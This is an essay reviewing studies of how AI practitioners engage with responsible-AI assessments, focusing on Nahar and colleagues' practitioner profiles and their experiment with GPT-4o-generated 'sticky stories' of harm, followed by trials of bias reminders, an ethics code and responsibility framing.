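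This inference is fair only if she had a choice. Economists infer people's preferences from the options they turn down, but someone who had no data on patients' incomes never had the option of comparing patients by income. The hypothetical engineer with a launch in ten days would also look Indifferent, although she rushed the form partly because she had a better way to prevent harm. An interviewer should therefore ask both what people did and what stopped them from acting.

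According to the accepted version of the paper by Nahar and colleagues, the first author reviewed the session notes and the tool's logs, looked for recurring patterns and assigned each participant to a profile. The authors call this process exploratory and did not use a codebook, a set of written rules for classifying answers. Two people coded the transcripts for signs of critical reflection and agreed well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). That figure doesn't cover the profiles, so another researcher might have sorted the participants differently.

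The notes and logs also covered the whole session, including how people reacted to the examples of harm. P15's ignorance, for instance, was exposed only by an example. The profiles are therefore less useful for predicting who will respond to such examples, because a person's response may have influenced which profile they were given.

The harms participants listed without help matched their profiles only loosely. Six participants, including at least one from every profile, listed no harms for the first goal. One of them was a Champion (P4). P5, the Indifferent, listed four harms, compared with an average of about 1.4. A manager who saw only these forms could easily have mistaken P5 for the Champion.

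### The championship score

Nahar and colleagues also gave each participant a championship score, which they used to adjust their statistical results for people's prior attitudes:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware of RAI |
| 1 | Actively opposes it |
| 2 | Acknowledges its importance but takes no action |
| 3 | Follows the processes reluctantly |
| 4 | Is willing to contribute but does not advocate RAI |
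| 5 | Actively promotes RAI practices among peers |

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 roughly match the Resistor, Indifferent, Follower and Champion profiles. Learners are harder to place because they are ignorant, which suggests a 0, but also willing, which suggests a 4.

The bottom of the scale is debatable. An engineer who has never heard of RAI scores 0. If she then attends a talk, decides the subject is a waste of time and tells her colleagues so, her score rises to 1, and a company that tracked the average score would count this as progress.

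This order makes some sense, because an opponent has at least thought about RAI and may change their mind if their objection turns out to be wrong. But someone who has never heard of RAI has no objection to overcome, and may be glad to help once a colleague explains it. People can also oppose RAI without knowing much about it. P17 opposed RAI and later admitted, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI."

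The researchers already scored awareness separately, from 0 (unaware) to 2 (aware). It would make more sense to record ignorance in the awareness score and leave the championship score blank for people who have no view yet.

The score also had no detectable relationship with how long people spent on the first goal or how many categories of harm they found. With 29 participants, only a strong relationship would have been easy to detect. Still, a measure of prior engagement should predict how people approach an impact assessment, and this one has not yet been shown to do so.

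### People who are hard to place

A Resistor can easily pose as an Indifferent, because neither does much RAI work and they differ mainly in what they say about it. If three of the six Indifferents were really Resistors, there were five Resistors rather than two.

Survey researchers can estimate how common an unpopular opinion is even when people hide it. A company could give 500 practitioners four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another 500, chosen at random, would get the same four plus "RAI assessments are a waste of time." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 percent of practitioners agree with the added statement. The company can use this estimate to correct its count of Resistors, but not to sort individuals, because the method doesn't reveal who holds the view.

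A Follower may also write excellent assessments. For example, an engineer on the hospital project might have a reviewer who sends back every vague answer. She finds that the model underestimates the stays of low-income patients and fixes it, but she would never have looked if the form hadn't required it. Her championship score is 3, while a colleague who is willing to help but never gets around to it scores 4, even though the patients are better off with her. Her profile is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company dropped the form. She would probably stop looking for such problems, while a Champion would continue.

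Experts who refuse to fill in a responsible-AI (RAI) assessment but fix harms anyway are the hardest to sort into a profile. Suppose a security engineer calls her company's assessment useless and won't complete it. She then spends a week testing whether the code assistant reveals passwords, and removes the ones she finds from its training data. She talks like a Resistor, but her work shows more concern for users than most completed assessments do. She isn't quite a Champion on the 0-to-5 scale either, because she doesn't promote RAI to anyone. If what people do matters more than what they say, the researchers should count her as engaged and treat her complaint as feedback on the assessment.

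All three cases are hard to sort because the profiles combine opinions, conduct and motives. It would be safer to record each separately. An earlier study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), did part of this by examining developers' concerns alongside their actions in three healthcare projects. For the security engineer, a researcher could write "rejects the form, tests for leaks, wants to protect users," which is more useful to her manager than any of the five labels.

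### Types of person, responses to a workplace, or stages

At least two of the profiles describe more than personality. "Follower", for example, also describes the person's employer. The Followers all worked in organizations with mandatory harm assessments, governance teams and formal reviews. If P25 moved to a start-up with no such rules, P25 would have nothing to follow, and the same attitude would look like indifference.

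"Learner" describes how much a person knows, which should change with experience, so it is the profile most like a stage. People may return to it, however. An expert on fairness in lending may become a Learner again on her first project with a chatbot. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 people who teach RAI in industry and found that practitioners keep learning from one another as they do RAI work.

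Resistors and Champions come closest to being lasting types, because both have firm views about the work. But P17 conceded several points in a session of about an hour. A person's views can also vary by subject. For example, a developer who campaigns for privacy may think fairness testing is pointless.

People don't move through the five profiles in a fixed order either. Nahar and colleagues describe a different path for each group of non-champions, although they originally hoped to turn non-champions into champions and the championship score makes it look as if everyone should climb from 0 to 5. None of these paths leads through the other profiles, so a Resistor can start taking a risk seriously without first becoming Indifferent and then a Follower. People can also become less engaged, as when a Champion gives up after years without support.

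A single session can't show whether a profile comes mainly from the workplace or from personal attitudes, so for now the profiles work best as descriptions of how someone engaged with a particular task at a particular time. Researchers could test how stable the profiles are by following several hundred practitioners for three years, including many who change employers. If profiles usually changed with the employer, the workplace would probably be the main influence. If most people kept their profiles at companies with very different rules, personal attitudes would matter more.

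### What an attitude scale can measure

Describing practitioners with questionnaires takes less work. *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering* (Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues, 2026) develops the RAISE scale, a set of 15 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Seven concern avoiding harm, three transparency and five privacy. One of the privacy statements is "Privacy training before working with AI systems is essential to me."

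The researchers tested the scale on 235 people in Germany, of whom 140 were students, interns or apprentices and 88 were working engineers. They had planned a separate part on fairness, but the answers to it were almost indistinguishable from those on avoiding harm and taking responsibility, so they merged the three. The scale therefore can't identify someone who cares about privacy and safety but dismisses fairness.

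Average scores were high, at 3.95 for avoiding harm, 4.10 for transparency and 3.90 for privacy. Some statements mentioned a drawback, which makes them a better test of attitude, but people still tended to agree that they should assess the consequences of using AI "even if this increases required time and costs" (4.19). The lowest average, 3.46, was for a statement about the importance of checking whether other people use the same AI systems for harm. That fits developers' tendency to leave responsibility for such uses to somebody else, although most of the statements are about using AI rather than building it.

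Mirsch and colleagues included four questions to detect flattering answers and excluded 38 people as a result. They also warn that the scale measures what people believe they should do, not how they behave. An Indifferent could score as high as a Champion, because people can agree with a statement about time and costs without spending any time or money. Self-reported general knowledge of AI had almost no relationship with any of the three scores, and self-reported knowledge of privacy correlated only weakly with attitudes to privacy (0.17).

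Mirsch and colleagues suggest using the scale before and after training, but they have not yet tested it over time. It would probably work better for groups than for individuals. On the questions about avoiding harm, scores varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.56, and the reliability was 0.685, where 1 would mean no random error. A rough calculation, assuming the same reliability both times, shows how much an individual's score would have to change:

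- Typical error in one score: 0.56 × √(1 − 0.685) ≈ 0.31
- Typical error in the difference between two scores: 0.31 × √2 ≈ 0.44
- Change needed to rule out chance with 95 percent confidence: 1.96 × 0.44 ≈ 0.87

Someone who starts at the average of 3.95 can gain at most 1.05 points, so even a real improvement might be hard to distinguish from random error. Those errors largely cancel out across 200 employees, so a company could detect a much smaller change in their average score. It would still need to check whether the employees had started testing their systems differently.

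### Ratings of courses and companies

*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) describes orientations toward RAI in courses and other learning materials, not in people. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and 24 people who had developed RAI training or materials. Much of the material had a computational orientation, which presents fairness as something to calculate, for example by comparing a model's accuracy for different groups. Other material was procedural and taught people to use a toolkit or pass the company's review. Many interviewees wanted a third, sociotechnical approach that would also examine how a system affects people in a particular society.

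A course's orientation may influence what its students do. One educator worried that an exercise on word data would leave students thinking "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra." A purely procedural course could plausibly produce more Followers, though Madaio and colleagues did not test this. Their categories could help a company track whether its training had changed over five years. The company would have to examine employees' work to track the employees themselves, since two people can take the same course and come away with different attitudes. At one company, employees said they had heard of its RAI principles but couldn't name any.

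Job categories like those of Rismani and Moon don't measure engagement either, because they describe what a person can do but not how hard that person will push for responsible-AI work when a release date is close.

Organizational maturity models rate companies, usually on things like policies, staffing and training. Rakova and colleagues also described organizations. In some, RAI work "falls through the cracks" because nobody is sure whose job it is, while others have begun to build support for it into their existing structures. A company's rating is a poor guide to any one employee's engagement. A company with weak support can still have Champions, as the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed suggest. The organization that Nahar and colleagues observed would probably have earned a good rating despite its disengaged data scientists.

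## An experiment with stories of harm

The data scientists in the field study had templates, training and patient coaches, and they still did as little RAI work as they could. Nahar and colleagues concluded that the data scientists lacked a reason to care. For their experiment, the researchers built a program that takes a description of a practitioner's system and writes "sticky stories," short invented accounts of the harm that system might do.

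In one of these stories, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessibility elevator. His company adopts AI to schedule maintenance. The model learns that hardly anyone rides this elevator, so it delays its repairs and sends technicians to busier elevators. David complains, but the system has marked his elevator as low priority and nobody responds. The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours while important visitors tour the building. His account spreads on social media, and investigators discover similarly neglected elevators in dozens of buildings. The company faces millions of dollars in fines, settlements and repairs.

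The model in this story harms David because it treats low use as low importance, which a maintenance engineer might consider sensible. The harm doesn't depend on any data about disability.

### Why a surprising story might change someone's mind

The idea comes from transformative learning theory, which Jack Mezirow developed to explain how adults change beliefs they have long taken for granted. The change starts with a disorienting dilemma, an experience that conflicts with a person's assumptions and makes the person examine them. For example, an engineer who assumes that her model only ranks machines may read about a man stuck in an elevator because of the ranking.

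In the full theory, this is the first of ten stages. In later stages, the person questions old assumptions, discovers that others have had similar experiences, plans a course of action and tries out a new role, until the new outlook becomes part of ordinary life. This can take years, so an hour with a researcher can at best start the process.

Nahar and colleagues also draw on cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. The theory describes the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with what they believe or do. They can relieve it by changing their minds or by dismissing the information as nonsense, which is easy to do when a story is implausible.

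For advice on writing the stories, the researchers turned to *Made to Stick*, a book by Chip and Dan Heath about why people remember some ideas and forget others. They settled on five qualities:

| Quality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A harm the practitioner would not expect | Low use leads the model to neglect the one elevator David can ride |
| Concreteness | Particular people and visible events | David is trapped during the shareholder meeting |
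| Severity | Serious or widespread harm | Dozens of buildings have the same problem |
| Relevance | A close fit with the practitioner's own system | The reader's team builds maintenance software |
| Diversity | Different people and kinds of harm across the set | Another story concerns a technician |

### How the program writes a story

The practitioner enters what the system does, what it is for and an example of someone using it. A language model, GPT-4o, then lists people the system could affect, including some the team would probably overlook. For a movie recommender, most teams would think of viewers but might forget the producers, whose income depends on whether it recommends their films. The program gives these people characteristics such as age or ethnicity, pairs them with different kinds of harm and drafts a story for each pairing.

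First drafts tend to be bland, so the program shows them to the model as examples of what to avoid and asks for less typical stories. It sorts the new stories into ten groups by similarity and picks from the five smallest, where the unusual ones are likely to be. The picked stories go through up to three rounds of revision to make them more concrete and severe, and the program keeps the two with the most serious harm.

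For comparison, the researchers used a simple prompt to ask GPT-4o for stories of the same length, about 175 words. They then had GPT-4o rate 120 stories of each kind, written for applications such as voice assistants and demand forecasting. It rated 78 percent of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35 percent of the ordinary ones, and 99 percent as severe, compared with 68 percent. A researcher who rated another 30 stories mostly agreed with the model, except that it had overrated the severity of the ordinary stories.

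The sticky and ordinary stories differed most in concreteness. All the sticky stories counted as concrete, compared with only about 2 percent of the ordinary ones. The experiment therefore compared vivid stories with vague ones. A concrete story about a mild, predictable harm might have worked just as well, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### What happened in the sessions

Each of the 29 participants spent about an hour assessing a project of their own, thinking aloud while a researcher listened. They used a tool that imitates Microsoft's impact assessment and worked on two of its fairness goals, allocation and stereotyping, in random order. Each participant received a $35 gift card.

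Everyone did the first goal without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones, and anyone who wanted more could request up to three. The averages fit a split of 13 people with ordinary stories and 16 with sticky ones:

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first goal (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
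| Minutes on the second goal (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed for the first goal | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed for the second goal | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm found for the first goal | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories found for the second goal | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second goal as people with ordinary stories. As a group, they found about 22 new categories of harm, while the others found four.

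In their introduction, Nahar and colleagues report ten times more time and five times as many new categories, but the averages are a better guide to the results. The fivefold figure is rounded up from about 4.5. The tenfold figure is hard to derive from the averages, since time on the second goal doubled and the increase from the first goal to the second was 14 times as large (11.2 minutes against 0.8).

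### How much the stories explain

The task without stories always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second task, and the stories may not account for the whole rise from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes. The order matters less when comparing the two groups, since it was the same for both. But nobody did both tasks without stories, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary stories were better than none.

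The groups also differed before anyone saw a story. The people who later read sticky stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first goal, and the others spent 7.5. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 20 (p = 0.047), and it is the likely explanation because the researchers assigned people at random. But the lower starting time inflates the percentage increase. If the group with sticky stories had started at 7.5 minutes and still reached 16.6, its time would have risen by 121 percent instead of 207. The later difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for how long each person spent on the first goal.

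Reading time explains little of the added time, because the stories were equally long. At 240 words a minute, two stories take about a minute and a half to read and five take less than four minutes. People who asked for more stories would have read for longer, and some may have waited for the program to write them. P5 read five stories and spent 31 minutes on the second goal, but without P5 the average for sticky stories would still be about 15.6 minutes. Much of the added time must have gone to thinking, talking or writing. Some could also have gone to puzzling over a strange story, which can't be separated from careful thought by timing alone.

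The count of new categories exaggerates the difference more. A category was new if the person hadn't already used it for the first goal, so people who wrote little at first had more left to find. Five of the six people who listed no harms for the first goal later read sticky stories. For both goals combined, people averaged 2.19 categories with sticky stories and 1.54 with ordinary ones. That is about 40 percent more, a useful gain but much smaller than 4.5 times. Nahar and colleagues adjusted for the number of categories at the start, and the difference remained. However, the first version of their paper gives the same statistic, 18.25, for the effect of the starting categories and for that of the starting time, so one of the two may be a copying error.

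Some of the new categories may also have come directly from the stories. The program selects for unusual harms, so a person who reads two stories and writes down both harms may get credit for two new categories. The researchers saw people try to copy stories without further thought only in the group that read ordinary stories, but a person can borrow an idea without copying its words. The researchers could check for this by counting only the harms that weren't in the stories each person read.

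The recordings of people thinking aloud offer some evidence of this kind. Seventeen participants expressed surprise or enthusiasm, and 15 of them had read sticky stories, but this mostly confirms that the program wrote surprising stories. The stronger evidence is that nine people with sticky stories connected them to past incidents or wider systems, compared with four in the other group. Only people with sticky stories questioned their own assumptions. But one of them, P26, began to reconsider after looking at the word "demeaning," which appears in the title of Microsoft's fairness goal, so the form itself may have prompted the thought.

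### P17 and the faults of a coding tool

P17, a Resistor, worked on code generation and thought the societal harms in that field were "very low." P17 brought up software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, called it "the cliché example" and said it had nothing to do with generating code.

P17 was skeptical of the sticky stories at first, calling one "hypothetically possible, but very implausible." But after considering how the model might treat code that isn't in English, P17 conceded, "Sure, you can overfit to English. This is actually true." By the end, P17 accepted that problems previously regarded as "just tool issues" could be RAI issues. Nahar and colleagues describe this as a move from dismissal to skepticism, then to recognizing overlooked risks, and then to a broader idea of what RAI includes.

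P17 may only have learned a new name for familiar faults. Anyone who works on code generation probably knows that models can overfit, and "just tool issues" suggests that P17 had noticed such problems but had not thought of them as RAI issues. P17's closing remark, about not having known that certain things fall under RAI, is also about the definition. If P17 learned only a new name, a colleague with a good definition might have achieved the same result in five minutes.

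There is some evidence that the session changed more than P17's vocabulary. P17 listed no harms when the form asked for them, but found several new categories after reading the stories. Two months later, P17 reported thorough safety checks before adding training data and several layers of safety and legal filters. But the survey doesn't show whether P17 had already planned these, and neither the checks nor the filters address the bias toward English that P17 had acknowledged.

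A new label can be useful in itself. If a tool works badly on Portuguese comments, a team that sees only a bug may rank it below a slow menu, but a team that sees a fairness problem may ask who is getting worse code. To distinguish relabeling from a change of attitude, the researchers could give P17 an unfamiliar project six months later, without any stories. Someone who had learned only the label would probably list the technical faults they already knew, while someone whose attitude had changed would also try to find out whom the system might hurt.

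P30, the other Resistor, also left the first goal blank. After reading sticky stories, P30 proposed a simple filter to remove harmful comments from the training data and felt motivated to build it. The plan was specific, but P30 also called it "pretty painless to deploy", so it is weak evidence of commitment.

Both Resistors read sticky stories, so the experiment can't show how ordinary stories, or just an hour of attention from a friendly researcher, would have affected people like them.

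### P5 and the other profiles

For the first goal, P5, an Indifferent, listed four vague harms in seven minutes, all about allocation. With sticky stories, P5 worked for 31 minutes, asked for three extra stories and went back to each one several times. "I hadn't considered how stakeholder decisions would change based on these predictions," P5 said.

That remark is about something an accuracy score can miss: people who act on a prediction can harm someone even when the prediction is good. P5's remedies also became more specific, and included guidance from specialists for developing regions. P5 added only one harm from a new category, quality of service, so counting categories would show little benefit from the extra 24 minutes, even though P5 had begun to reason differently. P5 did not answer the follow-up survey, so it is unknown whether any of the plans went ahead.

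Nahar and colleagues describe the Indifferents' path from curiosity to critical reflection to planned action. All four Indifferents who read sticky stories became more engaged, while the two who read ordinary stories, including P3, did not.

The Followers split the same way. P1 first rejected the stereotyping goal, saying, "To be honest, I don't think this applies to this system." After reading a sticky story, P1 said, "Oh, man, this is topical!" P1 then connected the story to the country P1's wife came from and added harms from stereotyping. P23 realized that the team had never used human evaluators and probably should. All four Followers with sticky stories moved from complying with a requirement toward taking some responsibility for the result. The three with ordinary stories mostly continued as before, and P25 left both goals blank.

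Learners start by discovering a gap in their knowledge or by getting a broader view of a subject they already knew they had to study. P15 observed that a data scientist can retrain a model, but a government official who has to deal with its mistakes can't. The researchers had the impression that sticky stories taught Learners more than ordinary ones did. But the eight participants who found more than one new category, all with sticky stories, included no Learners. Two were Champions, even though the researchers saw no substantial difference between Champions who read sticky stories and those who read ordinary ones. With so few people in each profile, these comparisons are little more than impressions.

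The researchers' ideas about which quality works for whom are also untested. They suspect that surprise matters most to Indifferents, severity to Followers and diversity to Learners, while Resistors need stories that are both surprising and relevant. These guesses are reasonable, but the program aimed for all five qualities in every set of stories. Testing them would require stories that differ in only one quality, such as two accounts of the same elevator failure, with David waiting ten minutes in one and six hours in the other.

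In a later manuscript for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Nahar and colleagues say they repeatedly saw actions that match the first six of Mezirow's ten stages, along with signs of the seventh, planning a course of action. The early stages are plausible, since people were surprised and questioned their assumptions. But a person working alone with a researcher seems unlikely to show much of the fifth stage, recognizing that others have had similar experiences, or the sixth, exploring new roles. None of the signs the researchers looked for in the transcripts directly concerned new roles.

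### Two months later

The researchers later asked participants whether they had done anything as a result of the session and whether they had discussed RAI with colleagues. Nine people replied, six of whom had read sticky stories and three ordinary ones. At the time of the paper's first version, the researchers had contacted only 25 participants because the other four hadn't yet reached the two-month mark. By the later manuscript they had contacted all 29 but still had nine replies.

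All six people with sticky stories reported some change. P1 had recruited more diverse participants for data collection, and P2 had added explanations and a way for users to give feedback. P19 had brought in experts to review data, and P24 had adopted stricter labeling standards. P9 was assessing risks more deliberately, and P9's team had updated its terms and conditions to describe safeguards. Of the three people in the other group, P3 intended to use AI more responsibly but had no specific plan. P14 had plans and had passed some ideas to the company's RAI team. The third had changed nothing.

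These replies are encouraging, but ten of the 16 people who read sticky stories did not reply, and those who had acted had more reason to. The question also invited people to credit the session, and a team might have introduced stricter labeling anyway. New terms and conditions may protect the company more than its users. The researchers draw no statistical conclusions from the survey. Asking for evidence, such as P1's recruitment records from before and after the session, would have helped.

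### The later version and a related study

The main results, including the tables of times and harms and the headline multiples, are the same in the 2026 manuscript. But Nahar and colleagues are more cautious about using the stories regularly. In the first version, they suggested building sticky stories into checklists and model cards so that practitioners would see them repeatedly. In the later one, they warn that people would probably grow numb to extreme stories, and that such stories work better as an introduction to calmer, more detailed work. This warning is consistent with their suspicion that familiar news stories had already stopped making an impression.

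No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest study, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared people who read short stories about health applications with people who did not. Among those who read no stories, 79.1 percent of responses concerned privacy or well-being, while story readers' responses were spread more evenly over 17 types of harm.

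Their program first simulates a scene and then condenses it into five sentences. In one simulation, a stress monitor listens to a therapy session and gives the patient, Jordan, a score of 7.3 out of 10. It also suggests that Jordan may be hiding emotion in a "Southeast Asian expression style." Jordan sees the score on the screen and becomes hesitant. Someone thinking only about privacy could easily miss that showing the score might disrupt the therapy.

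This supports the general idea that stories help people think of more kinds of harm. But Zhao and colleagues compared stories with no stories, so their result can't show whether severe or surprising stories are better than ordinary ones. A more even spread across types of harm also isn't always better. If privacy is the main risk of a health app, a team should give it more attention than the other 16 types.

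### Invented harms and the charge of hype

A practitioner who thinks people exaggerate the harms of AI may not be reassured to learn that a program selects stories for severity. GPT-4o judged 89 percent of the sticky stories to be relevant, compared with 98 percent of the ordinary ones. Nahar and colleagues attribute the lower figure to stories that were too dramatic to relate to.

None of the five qualities requires a story to be likely, and adding details that make a story easier to picture also makes it less likely. Even if the model in the elevator story does postpone repairs to elevators that few people use, five more things have to happen: the elevator becomes unreliable, the company ignores David, he gets trapped during the meeting, his account goes viral, and investigators find the same problem elsewhere. If each has an even chance of following the one before, the probability that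 all five happen is about 3 percent (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

Selecting stories for severity can also distort a team's priorities. A wheelchair user who waits two extra days for a repair may miss two days of work, and this could happen hundreds of times for every person trapped during a shareholder meeting. But the program would probably drop the delayed repair because it makes a weaker story. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that extreme stories may hide harms that are subtle or build up slowly. They also warn that language models may rely on stereotypes, and that an unrealistic story can damage the credibility of RAI in general.

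The sessions showed little sign of such a backlash. Six participants reacted badly to at least one story, but those with sticky stories tended to qualify their criticism or find something useful in the story anyway. P26 thought one was "a little far-fetched" and then immediately connected it to a personal experience of harassment. People often rejected the particular events and went on to discuss a more realistic problem in their own system, as P17 did. But they were talking to the researchers who had supplied the stories, and might have been less polite among colleagues.

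Adding plausibility as a sixth quality would help. Zhao and colleagues already assess whether their stories depict realistic AI behavior, and they include benefits as well as harms, which makes the stories less one-sided. Nahar and colleagues suggest checking stories for plausibility before anyone reads them, linking them to real incidents where possible, and including practical options for what to do next with each story. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) similarly recommends that any tool that suggests risks also suggest ways to reduce them. In its evaluation, AI assistance sometimes improved the quality of the impacts and remedies that teams proposed, but teams wanted the AI to help them think without replacing their judgment.

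A company that uses such stories should label them as invented and treat them as prompts for a test. The maintenance team can test David's story without deciding whether it is realistic. Using last year's records, it can compare how long the model delayed repairs to the least-used elevators with how long it delayed repairs to others with the same faults. If the delays were equal, the team can discard the story. If repairs to the accessibility elevators were delayed longer, the team can set a maximum delay for them, even if no one has ever been trapped.

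## Trials of reminders, training, ethics codes and games

The sticky-story experiment measured what 29 people said and wrote in about an hour. A larger trial from 2019 came closer to testing a product, because about 400 machine-learning engineers each built a working model and the researchers checked the models for bias.

### Four hundred models for one task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked every engineer to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of personal details found on a job application. The engineers trained their models on an international survey of adult skills, then made a total of 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 other people whose scores the researchers already knew. The researchers also included pairs of applicants who differed only in gender, to see whether the predicted score changed.

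Most of the engineers were students at a university machine-learning bootcamp, who did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31 percent had worked as software engineers for a well-known company. The other 60 were freelancers with nearly four years' experience.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. Their four-page summary gives the direction of the effects but not the size for each group:

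| What the engineers received | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative training data | Less bias and more hours of work |
| Unrepresentative data and a nontechnical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, with little of the gain due to less bias |
| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short paper on correcting such data | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but worse models overall than with the reminder alone |

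In the plan registered under the same title, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the unrepresentative data as a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic bias against women. A company could easily end up with such data if it has test scores only for its own staff, who include many male engineers but few female ones. A model trained on these scores may underestimate how well women in general would do. One common correction is to give underrepresented groups more weight. If female engineers make up 4 percent of the population but 1 percent of the records, each of their records counts four times.

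The reminder's effect is easy to misread, because a model can become more accurate without becoming fairer. Suppose a model underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, and its individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. After a reminder, the engineer checks the code more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 15:

- Average squared error before: 10² + 20² = 500
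- Average squared error after: 10² + 15² = 325

The error falls by 35 percent, but the model still underestimates women by 10 points. A companion paper, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020), calls reminders one of the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. The engineers' results support only the weaker claim that reminders improve accuracy.

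The technical paper helped the people who understood it, but most engineers didn't follow its advice. Those who did may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success doesn't show what would happen if everyone understood the paper. Still, the low uptake suggests that handing out instructions is a poor substitute for teaching. So does the behavior of the volunteers who ran every fairness metric without knowing what the metrics meant.

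Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But two men's models tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was more accurate than averaging two men's. A company may therefore gain accuracy by combining models built by men and women.

### Why better data led to more work

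About a third of the benefit of representative data came from engineers' greater effort, and the rest came from the data alone. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to rewards. According to the registered plan, the students' rewards included one of two randomly assigned amounts of extra credit, and the freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

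Cowgill and colleagues explain this by arguing that an extra hour of work improves a model more when the data are good. An engineer who keeps refining a model trained on distorted records may only reproduce the distortion more precisely, so it makes sense to stop earlier.

Some engineers who do the minimum on a fairness test may have concluded, correctly, that the data won't let them do much better, so their low effort isn't necessarily a sign of a bad attitude. Offering them a bonus without also paying for better data may achieve little. The one-third figure is less certain than the overall benefit because the researchers randomly assigned the data and the rewards but not the hours.

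The experiment also rewarded fairness, because everyone's grade or bonus depended on accuracy for a representative group of people. An engineer whose model stopped underestimating women therefore did better. At many companies, the test data have the same gaps as the training data, so correcting the bias may lower the model's score. The extra hours show that engineers work harder when the work is rewarded and likely to succeed, but they are weak evidence about whether the engineers cared about fairness.

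The experiment also predates coding agents. In 2019, engineers had to understand a correction method before they could apply it, and most didn't manage that. Today they could ask an agent to apply one, so a reminder that prompts them to ask might reduce bias more than it did then.

### One reading of a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

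Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure." In one, a developer could copy work files to a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers drew many of the dilemmas from an online forum for programmers. Because people can settle easy cases without a code, they favored dilemmas that had divided people in a pilot.

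The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the background page did not change this result.

The trial is good evidence that reading a code of ethics once has no large effect on what developers say they would do, but it could have missed a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others. Even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 vignettes. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the trial compared a detailed code with a general statement, and both may have had some effect.

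A questionnaire that places participants in an imaginary company also doesn't test some of the main uses of a code. An engineer can cite a code when refusing an order, and an employer can discipline someone who breaks it, but both uses require an organization that takes the code seriously.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run cleaner during them. Forty-two of the 105 professionals said they would build test-evading software. Among the students, 12 of the 44 who didn't mention the scandal when asked afterward about related news said they would too, but none of the 19 who mentioned it did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they see how their own work resembles a famous case.

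That is plausible, but students who remembered Volkswagen may have already cared more about ethics, or known which answer was right. Still, the result is some evidence that news stories can influence practitioners. It may matter that this story closely matched the decision they faced.

### Telling people whose job it is

A different text had a clearer effect. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) asked 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short passages, each presented as the consensus of leading AI experts. According to one, a programmer's job is mainly technical, and preventing bias is up to specialized teams, companies and governments. According to the other, programmers share that responsibility.

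Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." The average rating was 5.36 after the passage on shared responsibility and 4.72 after the other passage. The researchers call this outcome "moral imagination," but it measures stated intentions, and participants did not have to imagine a particular harm.

The difference came almost entirely from people who were less committed to equality between social groups:

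| Average intention to correct bias (1 to 7) | Passage denying responsibility | Passage on shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| More egalitarian half | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| Less egalitarian half | 3.71 | 5.02 |

The "less egalitarian" participants were easier to influence, although an advocate might expect them to resist. However, the researchers formed this group by splitting the sample at its median, which was 2.5 on a seven-point scale where higher scores mean less support for equality. The group therefore included many people who mildly favored equality, and may have included few determined opponents.

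Nobody read a neutral passage, so it is unclear whether one text raised people's intentions or the other lowered them. Many engineers already hear at work that ethics belongs to another department. If five minutes of reading that message can weaken their intentions, hearing it from managers for years might weaken them more.

The questions also closely resembled the passages. After reading that experts expect programmers to correct bias, participants only had to agree that they would do so. McNamara and colleagues' participants had to apply general rules to a specific dilemma, which is harder and closer to what people face at work. These differences may explain why a passage worked and the ACM code did not.

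### Arguments that lead managers to abandon AI

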